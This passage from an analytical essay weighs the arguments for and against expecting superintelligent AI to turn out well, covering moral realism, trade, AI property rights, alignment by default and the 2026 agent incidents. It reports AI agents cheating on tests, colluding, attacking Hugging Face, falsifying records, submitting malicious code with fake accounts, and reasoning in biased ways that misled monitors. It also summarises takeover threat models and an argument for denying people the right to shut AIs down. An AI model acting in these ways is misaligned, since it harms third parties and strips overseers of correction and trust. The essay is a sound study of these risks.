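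Even if internalism is true, and a judgement counts as moral only if it motivates, this may give little protection. A machine might be able to state every moral truth and predict exactly which acts violate them, yet not be motivated by any of them. Internalism implies that such a machine is not making moral judgements, but its behaviour would be the same. Instrumental convergence would also give a machine a reason to avoid any line of thought that might replace its goal. A short essay on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) notes that one popular requirement of rationality is an unwillingness to change one's desires. It adds that Kant's conclusion, if true, would cover only rational agents with conscious goals and values, while a machine could be "superintelligent in practice" without being such an agent.

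### Mammals and mind children

Goertzel's optimism relies less on moral philosophy. In *Why “Everyone Dies” Gets AGI All Wrong*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares, he grants that a brilliant mind could in theory have stupid values, but thinks that in practice certain kinds of minds develop certain kinds of values. He says that mammals are more intelligent than reptiles and tend to be warmer in temperament, and that humans extend compassion further than most other mammals because their intelligence lets them empathise with creatures unlike themselves. He sees no reason to expect a system that understands the universe deeply to pursue one goal pig-headedly. Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) had already argued, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, over whether a machine whose final goal was to solve the Riemann hypothesis would simply become very good at solving it.

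The comparison with animals is weak evidence, because mammals differ from reptiles in more than intelligence. Mammals suckle their young, and many live in groups, so natural selection favored attentiveness to one another. Octopuses are also intelligent, but mostly solitary. A machine has no such ancestry, so its goodwill would have to come from somewhere else. Human treatment of animals is an uncomfortable precedent for how more intelligent machines might treat humans. People do not extend compassion as far as their empathy would allow. Salib and Goldstein (2026), a law professor and a philosopher, point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that industrial mistreatment of farm animals is legal and common, and that many consumers will pay very little to prevent it.

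Goertzel's later work gives a further reason to doubt that greater intelligence would bring goodwill or cooperation, because its account of evil makes no exception for a superintelligence. In September 2026 he described evil as an imbalance that can overtake individuals, companies, nations and combinations of people and AI, usually when they struggle with others over limited resources.

Most of Goertzel's positive case is about how people build AI. He says people will create "mind children" that start with some version of human values and the purpose of serving at least some humans, rather than pick a mind at random. His own team is designing a system, Hyperon, for self-understanding and moral agency. He wants thousands or millions of people to share in governing such systems, and wants the systems to gain their early experience in education, healthcare and science. He expects better results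 from this approach than from building systems around narrow rewards, such as predicting the next word or maximising one company's profit, but says that nothing can guarantee a good outcome.

These are reasons to build AI in a particular way, and the leading companies are not doing so. Goertzel also opposes a halt, which he thinks would leave AI to a small elite or to unscrupulous developers working in secret. But his argument gives limited support to the claim that things will go well if the leading companies carry on as they are.

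### Superwisdom

The Superwisdom thesis is a bolder attempt to derive values from intelligence. It starts from the premise that a recursively self-improving system needs standards of evaluation to tell improvements from damage. According to the thesis, the system would apply the same standards to its own goals, and a mind capable of turning the planet into paperclips would notice that wanting a large number of paperclips is pointless. It would come to value efficiency, elegance and complexity, which the thesis treats as objective features of the world, and would preserve human beings as a rare and intricate example of these qualities.

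The difficulty is in the step from judging improvements to judging goals. A system needs a standard to tell whether a change is an improvement, but its existing goal can supply one. If its goal is to make paperclips, a change is an improvement when it leads to more paperclips. The system could apply that test through a thousand rounds of self-improvement without evaluating whether paperclips are worth making. Evaluating that would require a further standard, and the thesis has to assume that this standard would favour complexity and elegance. Even a standard that favoured complexity would not necessarily favour people, since a superintelligence might be able to make things far more complex than we are.

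The outcome predicted by the thesis, "selective preservation", is not reassuring either. Under it, a superintelligence would keep human populations at a scale it judged suitable, in close-knit communities of multi-generational families, and would transform the mass technological society in which most people now live. The survivors would have no say, so if the arrangement were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe.

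### Whose good an impartial morality serves

If all three premises are true, and a superintelligence discovers the correct morality and follows it, whether people would do well depends on what that morality requires. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* considers some of the moral systems philosophers have proposed. A utilitarian AI, which aims at the greatest total wellbeing, would at first glance want us to be happy. But if the same energy could support far more happiness in digital minds than in human ones, an impartial utilitarian AI would favour giving the energy to the digital minds. An AI that followed Kant would treat every reasoning being as an end and never merely as a means. It would not lie to people or kill them, but it might feel no obligation to help them flourish.

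A committed moral realist could answer that if the correct morality favours replacing us, we have no legitimate complaint. That may be so, but the answer concedes premise 2, which concerns whether a superintelligence's aims would suit *us*. The hope requires that there is a true morality, that superintelligences would discover and obey it, and that it gives considerable weight to existing human beings. Someone who finds each of these claims fairly likely has reason for some hope but not for confidence, because all of them must be true.

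### A day's work worth forty goods

The argument from trade requires much less of a superintelligence, which wouldn't have to care about anyone. Its defenders say that the law, more than benevolence, is why people seldom murder one another for resources. Conquest is risky and destroys much of what the conqueror wants, and each ally recruited to a plot might expose it. An AI with strange aims could instead get rich legally and spend the money on those aims. The usual objection is that a superintelligence would do everything better than people, so it would have nothing to buy from them. The economic principle of comparative advantage answers this objection, because two parties can both gain from trade even when one is better at everything.

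Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI can make 1,000 goods or perform 100 services in an hour, while a person can make one good or perform half a service. The AI is better at both, but it gives up ten goods for each service it performs, while the person gives up only two. Both therefore gain if the person performs services for the AI in exchange for between two and ten goods each. In an eight-hour day, the person could perform four services or make eight goods. The AI could perform those four services in 2.4 minutes, but it could make 40 goods in that time. At five goods per service, the person receives 20 goods instead of making eight, and the AI ends up with 20 more goods than if it had performed the services itself.

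So far the AI could only trade with the person or leave them alone. Now suppose the AI could produce 50 goods a day with the land and energy that keep the person alive.

| What the AI does | Its gain per day, in goods |
|---|---|
| Buys the day's work for 20 goods | 20 |
| Buys it for 8, the least the person would accept | 32 |
| Forces the person to work for nothing | 40 |
| Takes the land and energy | 50 |

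The LessWrong post *why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory of comparative advantage predicts mutual benefit only under certain conditions. Someone who can force people to work, or simply take their resources, doesn't have to pay them, and taking the resources is more profitable than even forced labour.

Greater ability strengthens the AI's incentive to seize the person's resources. If the AI becomes ten times better at producing both goods and services, it still gives up ten goods to provide a service, so the person's day is still worth at most 40. But if its use of land and energy improves in the same proportion, the person's resources would yield 500 goods a day instead of 50. If a failed attempt at seizure loses the AI only its trade with the person, which brings in 20 goods a day, the chance of success needed to make an attempt worthwhile falls from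 40% to 4%. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* reaches the same conclusion with an example in which an AI rebels at ever lower odds of success as it becomes more efficient. Comparative advantage will lead the AI to trade with people who already have guarantees against seizure, but it does not create those guarantees.

Trade can also fail people without any violence. In this example, someone who owns no land or energy can earn at most 40 goods a day but has to pay 50 for those resources, because that is what they are worth to the AI. *On comparative advantage and agi* notes that the principle shows who should do which task to maximise output, not whether anybody's pay will be enough, and that there are fewer horses today than there used to be. A person who owns the resources can live on them and sell labour as well. Since survival here depends on ownership rather than the value of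 people's work, the argument from trade is incomplete without a reason why a superintelligence would respect what people own.

### Making peace pay

One answer is to give AI systems legal protection. *Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that AIs which fear being shut down or modified have an incentive to pretend to be aligned, whereas legally protected AIs could pursue their goals openly and negotiate. Salib and Goldstein model this idea as a game. In a 2025 AXRP podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib explains that they assume AIs have goals that only partly overlap with ours, not goals exactly opposed to ours.

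Under present law an AI system is property. Its owner may retrain or delete it, so a system whose aims differ from its owner's has reason to resist. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans and AIs each choose whether to attack the other. If neither attacks, each receives 3,000 units of value. If only one attacks, it receives 5,000 and the other receives nothing. If both attack, each receives 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up with a third of what they would have received in peace. A treaty would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it.

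They propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for injuries. Courts could then enforce small bargains, such as trading computing power for a vaccine. If each bargain is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 bargains give each side 5,001 units, slightly more than it would gain from a successful attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, but war is one too, because a side that expects an attack should still attack first.

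The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of bargains needed. That holds only if the discount is tiny. If each bargain counts for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3 ÷ 0.001, or 3,000 units, which is less than the payoff from attacking. The discount could represent impatience, or the chance that trading will end because human work loses its value. Billions of bargains might take place in a short time, which would make the discount on each one very small, but whether it would be small enough depends on facts about the future economy that are outside the model. The model also requires that neither side know when the last bargain will come. If both knew, each would plan to attack then, and so would have reason to strike before the other did.

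Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence. Indian cities with a history of commerce between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. These findings support the general claim that trade reduces violence, but the people in these studies had roughly equal abilities, and none of them could have replaced their trading partners with something better.

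How much people could get by bargaining with an AI depends heavily on the balance of power. In one of Salib and Goldstein's illustrations, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side would have an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would do better under any division that gives each of them more than 40%. If the AI would instead win 99 times in 100 and the war would destroy only 1% of resources, the AI could expect about 98% from fighting, and people could bargain for just under 2% at most. Two per cent of a vast economy might still be a comfortable living, but people would have to trust the AI to keep to the deal as its advantage grew.

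Salib and Goldstein do not claim that granting AIs rights would prevent conflict with every superintelligence. An AI short of computer chips might gladly pay people to maintain its machines, because people don't need chips to live. An AI short of energy would do better to seize the power supply and let people "starve in the dark", though a very capable one might build fusion reactors instead. If an AI needs nothing from us and is powerful enough to win easily, granting it rights makes no difference, and in their words "we are dead either way". They expect rights to help with AIs of moderate power, a broad class that could include some superintelligences. But they also expect conflict if the law stays as it is, so their argument supports legal reform and gives no reason to expect a good outcome by default.

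### AIs that need one another's trust

Guive Assadi of Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI laboratories, argues in *The case for AI property rights* that people could be safe even when nobody wants their labour. Assadi gives the example of Alaska, whose wealth of about $1 trillion the other 49 American states could confiscate by amending the constitution or by war, which they would easily win. Assadi's main explanation for why they don't is that everyone else would then wonder whose property was next, and would stop investing. Likewise, AIs that rely on secure property in their dealings with one another would have a reason to leave human property alone. Even a system that wanted only paperclips could get them by working, investing its wages and buying them.

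Assadi's evidence that insecure property is ruinous comes from Soviet Russia, where the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops between 1918 and 1921. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), he says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war was also under way, so confiscation cannot account for the whole decline. The confiscation also affected most of the economy, whereas seizing the property of one separate group may do much less damage to everyone else's confidence. Assadi argues that removing the Cherokees from their land hurt the United States through costlier wars and lost trust among other tribes, but settlers kept investing in their own property.

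Daniel Filan, the interviewer, objects that AIs could agree to dispossess only those who produce nothing, so productive AIs would have nothing to fear. Assadi replies that as AI keeps improving, every AI will eventually be obsolete, so none will want a rule that lets the others liquidate the useless. He also asks why people couldn't be upgraded too, if AIs could escape obsolescence through constant upgrades. Filan answers that software is probably much easier to upgrade than a brain. AIs could also adopt a rule that protected only retired AIs. Assadi thinks this unlikely, because most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and future coalitions might well include both people and AIs.

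He accepts that the argument fails if one AI outgrows all the others, since it would have no partners to alarm. That could happen if AI improved itself very rapidly using only existing computers, and he puts the chance of this at 5–10%. He last edited the essay in January 2026, before the acceleration in AI progress that Amodei reports. The argument also fails if many AIs can act as one. Assadi doubts that different AIs would coordinate so well, since neural networks are opaque even to themselves and no AI could be sure that another would keep its promises. But Salib and Goldstein note that millions of copies of a single system are in effect one decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. Such copies would have little reason to fear one another.

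Legal protection for AIs also carries risks. *Against Coercion* (2026) would give AIs inalienable ownership of their weights, the learned numbers that make up a neural network, and of the computing resources they need to exist. It predicts that AIs would value this ownership partly because it would protect them from each other. But if people had no right to alter or switch off an AI, they would lose their usual means of correcting one that turned out badly. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs any right to improve themselves, copy themselves or keep their workings private, because each could upset the balance that makes peace worthwhile.

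Assadi's worst historical case is Tasmania, where British settlers arrived with vastly superior technology, shared no legal system with the inhabitants and destroyed their society within decades. He concludes that AIs are more likely to dispossess us if a powerful and separate AI society appears suddenly than if many kinds of AI develop gradually inside human institutions. A slower transition would make it easier to ensure that AIs depend on the same property law as everyone else, so anyone who hopes for peace through trade has a reason to want AI to advance slowly.

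## Whether training on human data produces good values

Developers build today's leading AI systems by first training a large language model to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing, a stage called pretraining. Predicting an apology, or the end of a detective story, requires some understanding of how people judge one another. Developers then reward some responses over others until the model reliably answers in the character of a helpful and honest assistant. If this process gives systems good aims, and continues to do so as they become more capable, premise 2 is false, regardless of the truth about moral realism or comparative advantage.

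Optimists call this alignment by default. Older theory predicted that the harder developers trained a system on an imperfect measure of success, the more it would pursue that measure, or something stranger, instead of what they intended. Developers have since trained models much harder, and the models have mostly become better at doing what developers intend. Optimists argue that pretraining gives a model detailed knowledge of what people consider good and bad, so later training only has to select a decent character. They add that a well-behaved model can then help supervise its successor, which starts with a similar character.

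Some experiments fit this account. In one by Apollo Research, a model playing a stock trader under heavy pressure to make money acted on an illegal tip and then covered it up. Optimists think it was guessing at what its managers wanted, as a human subordinate might. The model almost never behaved this way when its instructions strongly discouraged it, and almost always did when they strongly encouraged it. In 2025 Cundy and Gleave added a lie detector to a model's training reward, and the share of lies fell from 25% to 5%. Optimists add that models write out their reasoning before they act, and that nobody has found a plan to take over the world in that reasoning.

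The same models can cheat in smaller matters. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that the model cheated on impossible coding tasks 35% of the time, even when the instructions asked it to say if a task was infeasible. This is far less serious than plotting against humanity, but the model often disregarded a plain statement of what the user wanted.

### Evolution and gradient descent

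Yudkowsky and Soares expect that training won't give an AI the values its developers intend, and they argue by analogy with evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left descendants, yet it produced people who love ice cream and use contraception. Nobody watching early humans could easily have predicted either. Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI's eventual preferences will be just as loosely related to what its developers trained it for.

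Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that evolution has little in common with gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. (Like Assadi, they work at Mechanize, whose business depends on AI development continuing.) Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing of what an animal learns during its life, so it shapes motives coarsely and indirectly. Gradient descent directly adjusts all of a network's numerical settings in whichever direction would have improved the output. In their view, evolution is more like training a program that then trains a network. Quirks that arise from such an indirect process are unsurprising, and are weak evidence about a network that developers train themselves. Barnett and colleagues prefer to compare training with a human upbringing. A child raised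 where everybody thinks it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably grow up thinking so too.

The difference in precision is real, and it greatly weakens the ice cream example. But gradient descent precisely controls only the output on the training examples, and different motives can produce the same output. The comparison with upbringing also assumes social instincts that children are born with and networks lack.

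Carlsmith sees two further advantages that developers have over evolution. No early animal had a concept of reproductive fitness, so selection could not turn fitness itself into a motive, whereas a pretrained model already has concepts of honesty and harm when developers start to shape its character. Developers can also test a model in unfamiliar conditions as often as they like to see what it does, while evolution involved no such testing. So the history of our species doesn't show that training must fail, and the behaviour of the systems themselves is better evidence of whether it works.

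### Failures that look human

Yudkowsky and Soares cite several examples of bad behaviour by AI models, including Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to let a person die in an invented scenario to avoid being replaced, Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and chatbots flattering their users or drawing them into delusions. They attribute all this to "alien drives" that overlap only partly with helpfulness. Barnett and colleagues answer that every example is recognisably human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter, and Hitler was a person. They add that the failures are rare, as they are among people. They also think that because Yudkowsky and Soares favour making humans more intelligent, the two should accept a superintelligent AI that is morally similar to a human.

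The resemblance between AI and human behavior is limited evidence for either side. A system that learned how to behave from human text will tend to misbehave in human ways whatever is going on inside it. A human character also isn't much reassurance in something vastly more powerful than everyone else, and Carlsmith remarks that he would not want a human being as all-powerful dictator of the universe either. He also mentions a record of a model's reasoning in which it considers cheating on a test and repeatedly lapses into meaningless phrases about "illusions" and "marinade", which does not read like human thought.

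The two sides also disagree about what an AI's good behaviour shows about its values. Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to an AI's friendliness, because its developers repeatedly trained it to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues object that any kindness could be dismissed this way. A colleague who brings biscuits to the office might be planning to poison everyone, but without specific evidence the suspicion is silly. They are right that the mere possibility of hidden malice is not evidence of it. But we trust the colleague partly because we know a great deal about human beings, and the colleague, unlike the AI, has not spent months being rewarded for appearing kind.

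Carlsmith argues that, to be consistent, anyone who became more worried when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved bizarrely in 2023 should become less worried as later assistants behave well. If models were aliens with a secret preference for a world without people, he would expect some of them to have reasoned their way to a takeover by now, since they are nearly capable enough to scheme. As of December 2025 he knew of no such case. This is fair evidence against strange ambitions in current models, but weaker evidence against them in a system that could recognise when such reasoning would give it away.

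### When imitation runs out

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of the optimists' description of present models but still expects disaster. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), he presents his argument as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. Nobody founds a successful company or invents a new science by acting at random, so something must explain how a capable system finds the rare actions that work. Byrnes thinks there are only two practical explanations. Either the system imitates what skilled people do, or it has preferences about the future and searches for actions that would satisfy them. He calls the second consequentialism.

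A system trained to imitate people is mild, because most of the people it imitates are not ruthless. Reinforcement learning, a form of search in which a program tries things out and training strengthens whatever earns reward, does not have this effect. Researchers who built such programs before language models existed found that the programs exploited every loophole in the objective. Even an innocent aim such as "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to maximise the probability of happiness, perhaps by forcibly drugging the person, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying". Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to prevent this in general.

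He then argues that if language models keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation, they will never go far beyond what people already know, and superintelligence will come from another kind of AI that relies on search. If somebody does find a way to take language models that far, they will do it by adding the full power of search. In both cases, he expects the resulting superintelligence to be ruthless unless researchers invent something new.

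To explain why imitation would not be enough, Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans went from the Stone Age to a global economy without outside help. To make similar progress, the models would need a way to select which new ideas to keep, and Byrnes argues that this could only be a test of the ideas' results. Over the centuries, what the models had learned from human text would fade until only the effects of that test remained.

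Critics in the discussion below the dialogue replied that people also pursue goals and are not usually ruthless, so a system that begins as an imitation of a person might keep humanlike goals as it becomes better at reaching them. They also questioned Byrnes's premise that present models owe their abilities almost entirely to imitation, given how much reinforcement learning developers now use. If the premise is right, the good behavior of current models is evidence about a kind of system that will never become superintelligent. If it is wrong, developers are already using the kind of training Byrnes fears, and its effects should be visible. The box experiment concerns the very long run, and nobody knows how much of the human character would remain when the first superintelligence appeared.

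Byrnes has since written, in *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (2026), that each side is right about something. He still holds his main claim, that careful thought about superintelligence gives strong reasons to expect it to scheme.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and was told that any other method would count as a failure. Perhaps 30–40% of the programs were impossible to break into that way. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, largely about how to cheat. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mainly to try to find out how the test would score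 them. Amodei cites this swarm in his case for pacing.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the episode from some 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning. The agents realised that the attack was unethical and outside their task. They joined because they expected the research into cheating to be broadly useful and were inclined to help their "peers". Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least one recognised the activity as malicious and kept out of it.

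At least a fifth of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all of them small and obvious tests. The agents were trying to fool the automatic scorer. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, writes that agents seldom seemed to want to deceive people. The summary describes an agent that attached a misleading description to a malicious code change as typical of the worst cases.

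The agents behaved much as Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, seeking information, access and allies to help them reach a trivial goal, and not like an alien mind with a secret plan for the universe. Their goal was to pass a test. Their behavior also counts against the simplest version of alignment by default, because they had learned the relevant norm well enough to state it, and most carried on anyway. Even their loyalty to one another was a human virtue misapplied, and OpenAI may have encouraged it by training agents to collaborate in some settings.

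About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an unreleased research model that the investigators call "highly persistent". Most of the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model running without its usual cybersecurity filters. Byrnes's case would be stronger if heavy reinforcement learning had caused the agents' behaviour, but the inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, and OpenAI withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. Wijk and colleagues could not run that model. They also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing.

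The attack required little ambition, which is worrying because a more capable swarm with an equally petty aim could do far more damage. People would also depend even more on other AIs to tell them what had happened.

### Knowing better and attacking anyway

Later the same month the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that agents in its own tests had acted against real people. It had asked them to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access switched on and some safety filters off. In the worst case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). AISI says no real-world harm resulted. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the task in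 nine of its 43 runs.

In its reasoning, the model often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation. This may have been an innocent mistake. To test that explanation, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the evaluation in simulation and questioned models about what its scope allowed. Mythos 5 gave invalid justifications for believing that the people were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results.

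This is a very direct test of the old reply to the optimists, that knowing human values is not the same as having them. The model could give the right answer about harm but often did not act on it.

Anthropic found the same pattern when it examined four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions had told the models they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In one case, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used credentials from one of them to reach a security company's database. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the model kept writing that it was in a simulation, but Anthropic later withdrew that explanation. Researchers re-ran the model from partway through the incident with stronger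 signs that its surroundings were real. It more readily admitted that it might do harm, but its actions barely changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Two other models did somewhat better. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realised the systems were real, although it carried on in most re-runs. Claude Opus 4.7 knew its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. If models are aligned by default, one would expect them to change course in this way when they learn what people want.

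Anthropic calls the underlying faults recklessness and "biased reasoning", by which the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue. Both are familiar human weaknesses, as Barnett and colleagues would point out. They also make oversight harder. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted that reasoning. Newer monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught such behaviour.

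### How rare the failures are, and whether they are getting rarer

Much in these reports supports the optimists. No Claude model in the four incidents pursued a goal beyond its assigned task, tried to hide what it had done or enlisted other agents. Anthropic searched about 481 million records for similar cases and found none as serious. Other evaluators tested four frontier models as coding assistants in an AI laboratory and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research. Two of the models often refused to help with that research, but they did so openly. METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in June that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish hard tasks, but that outside artificial scenarios it knew of no agent taking egregious action to gain long-term power.

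The July attack did not overturn that last finding, because the agents sought access so they could cheat on a test. How reassuring the finding is depends on whether agents will still lack long-term aims as they take on longer work. An agent trying to complete a year-long project by any available means has reasons to hold on to power for that year.

How rare misconduct looks depends on what one counts.

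| Setting | Rate of harmful conduct |
|---|---|
| All agents in OpenAI's test | About 700 of tens of thousands joined the attack |
| Agents active on the message board as the attack spread | Over 90% of 533 joined |
| Mythos 5 in AISI's test | 9 of 43 runs included unsanctioned actions |
| Mythos 5 in Anthropic's re-creation of its incident | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in the same re-creation | About 30% |

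The first two rows describe the same attack. Few of OpenAI's agents took part, but nearly all of those that came across it did. So a low overall rate may mean that models have sound dispositions, or only that they seldom meet situations that bring out bad ones. Many of the everyday conversations that Barnett and colleagues rely on show only how models behave in easy situations.

The last two rows are the best news for optimists, since they show a large improvement from one generation of models to the next. Biased reasoning has also declined across Anthropic's released models, and additional alignment training reduced it on a held-out test, which is evidence that such training contributed to the decline. It is less clear how much of the improvement would carry over to real situations. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.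 XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of better training or because they are aware of being tested.

Even if all of the improvement is genuine, its value depends on how much harm a single failure can do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people give a model a billion tasks a year and that one in a million puts it in a situation like these. If it acted harmfully in 80% of those situations, it would do so 800 times a year, and at 30% it would do so 300 times. For ordinary harms this is solid progress. But if any one of those acts could destroy humanity, and the acts were independent of one another, the rate would have to fall to about 0.07% for humanity to have an even chance of surviving the year. Current models cannot do harm on that scale,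 but a superintelligence might be able to, and in that case a failure rate that is tolerable now would be fatal.

### Repeated correction and the first critical attempt

People made cars, aircraft and electricity safe by using them, seeing what went wrong and fixing it. Barnett and colleagues expect AI to follow the same course and say it already has. In their account, OpenAI's models became far easier to control from GPT-1 to GPT-5 because the company released them, watched for problems and corrected those it found, without anyone having to solve alignment first.

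Yudkowsky and Soares think this method will fail once an AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Before then, developers can test the AI and change it. Afterwards, whatever they have done must already work, because a superintelligence that tries to kill us will succeed, so in their view humanity gets only one critical attempt. Yudkowsky and Soares don't think gradual progress helps. They compare AIs to captive dragons, which will roast their keepers once fully grown, whether they grew quickly or slowly.

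Barnett and colleagues deny that there is a sharp line between AIs that people can control and AIs that could overpower them. Microsoft, for example, is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off, but it could not conquer the world. They argue that AIs will pass through a similar middle range, able to resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and that people will learn from what happens there. They also compare AI development to a programme to breed ever cleverer humans, which would have more than one chance to get things right because it would take many generations to produce people who could overpower everybody else.

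A middle range of capability would certainly help, but there would still be a critical attempt. Even if capability rises smoothly, there will be a first occasion on which an AI could succeed in a takeover if it tried, unless people prevent such an occasion from ever arising. Lessons from earlier systems may or may not carry over to it. Correcting mistakes works dependably when failures are survivable, somebody notices them, and the system that made the mistake resembles the one that will face the next test.

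Carlsmith accepts that there may be such a first occasion and tries to make it less of a leap. He argues that an AI can behave strangely on some inputs without doing so on the ones that matter, and that strange behaviour need not involve seizing power. Yudkowsky has argued that value is fragile, but there is no equally developed argument that corrigibility, the readiness to accept correction and shutdown, is fragile too. Carlsmith would have developers test a system thoroughly at one level of ability before giving it more freedom, so that it never gains dangerous new opportunities and a new level of intelligence at once. He compares the system to a digital copy of a human brain. One might get to know such a person well enough to trust them with a grave responsibility, but it would be foolish to hand it over on the day they also took an untested drug to boost their intelligence.

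Carlsmith's plan faces two difficulties. Recursive self-improvement could make each jump in ability large and leave little time for testing between jumps. A scheming AI would also pass the tests, so developers would have to rule out scheming some other way. Carlsmith claims only that researchers can study these problems, and that calling AIs "alien" does not show that the problems are unsolvable.

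The 2026 incidents were survivable failures, and the companies responded much as Barnett and colleagues would hope, with new tests, tighter isolation and better monitors. But Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at OpenAI, calls the Hugging Face attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*.

Correction also depends on finding the failure in time. Anthropic admits that its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct as serious as Mythos 5's. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, two months before the attack on Hugging Face. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents took place in January, but the company's first search for such cases missed it, and nobody identified it until August.

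## How large the harm could be, and what its size justifies

The AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage, so people could learn from them. Premise 3 is that a superintelligence with the wrong aims could do total and permanent harm, after which nobody could apply the lesson.

### A disaster with no inquiry afterwards

The survivors of even a terrible plague could find out what had happened and guard against the next one. After extinction, nobody would be left to do so. For this reason, Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), written in answer to a survey about making society more resilient to AI, objects that the survey's questions take human survival for granted. A permanent loss of control differs slightly, because the survivors might understand exactly what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it.

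Liability law gives a company a motive to be careful by making it pay for the damage it causes, but this fails for extinction because nobody would be left to sue. The company's executives would still have a personal motive to be careful, since they would die too. That motive is much weaker than the whole loss would justify, because nearly all of the loss would fall on other people.

People disagree about whether an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate climate change for the RAND Corporation in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They concluded that extinction would be extremely hard to bring about, because people are numerous, adaptable and widely scattered, but that they could not rule it out. This is a reason to think an accident would probably leave survivors. It is less reassuring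 about a superintelligence that wanted everyone dead and could keep trying for years, and it doesn't bear on humans permanently losing control, which could happen without anyone dying.

### Harm on somebody's orders

A superintelligence that obeyed people would still be dangerous, as Nielsen's imaginary cultist showed. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen 2024) gives the real example of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that tried to bring about the apocalypse in the 1990s. It had more than 10,000 recruits, some with scientific training, and one historian estimates that the police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people. The cult's attacks killed dozens. A superintelligence could give such groups the competence they have so far lacked.

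Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but other people can undo that training. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of further training made a freely available model far more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic agent.

Nielsen's larger worry is that there may be "recipes for ruin", technologies cheap and simple enough for a small group to use and destructive enough to end humanity. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that such recipes exist. Nobody knows of one today. One candidate is mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules. Some scientists think immune systems would fail to recognise them. Several researchers who had been working towards making them publicly gave up the work and explained why, so scientists do sometimes stop when they foresee a danger.

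Defenders would have superintelligence too, and could use it to design vaccines, screen orders for genetic material and catch plotters. Nielsen expects this to work well in the short term, but notes that nothing in nature guarantees that defence will be as easy as attack. Nielsen suspects that physicists and chemists take recipes for ruin more seriously than economists do because they have a better sense of what the physical world might still contain and a worse sense of scarcity. Nobody can currently settle how defence will compare with attack, so even perfect alignment would leave part of the risk in place, and an estimate that covers only AI systems escaping control will understate the total.

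### What informed people expect

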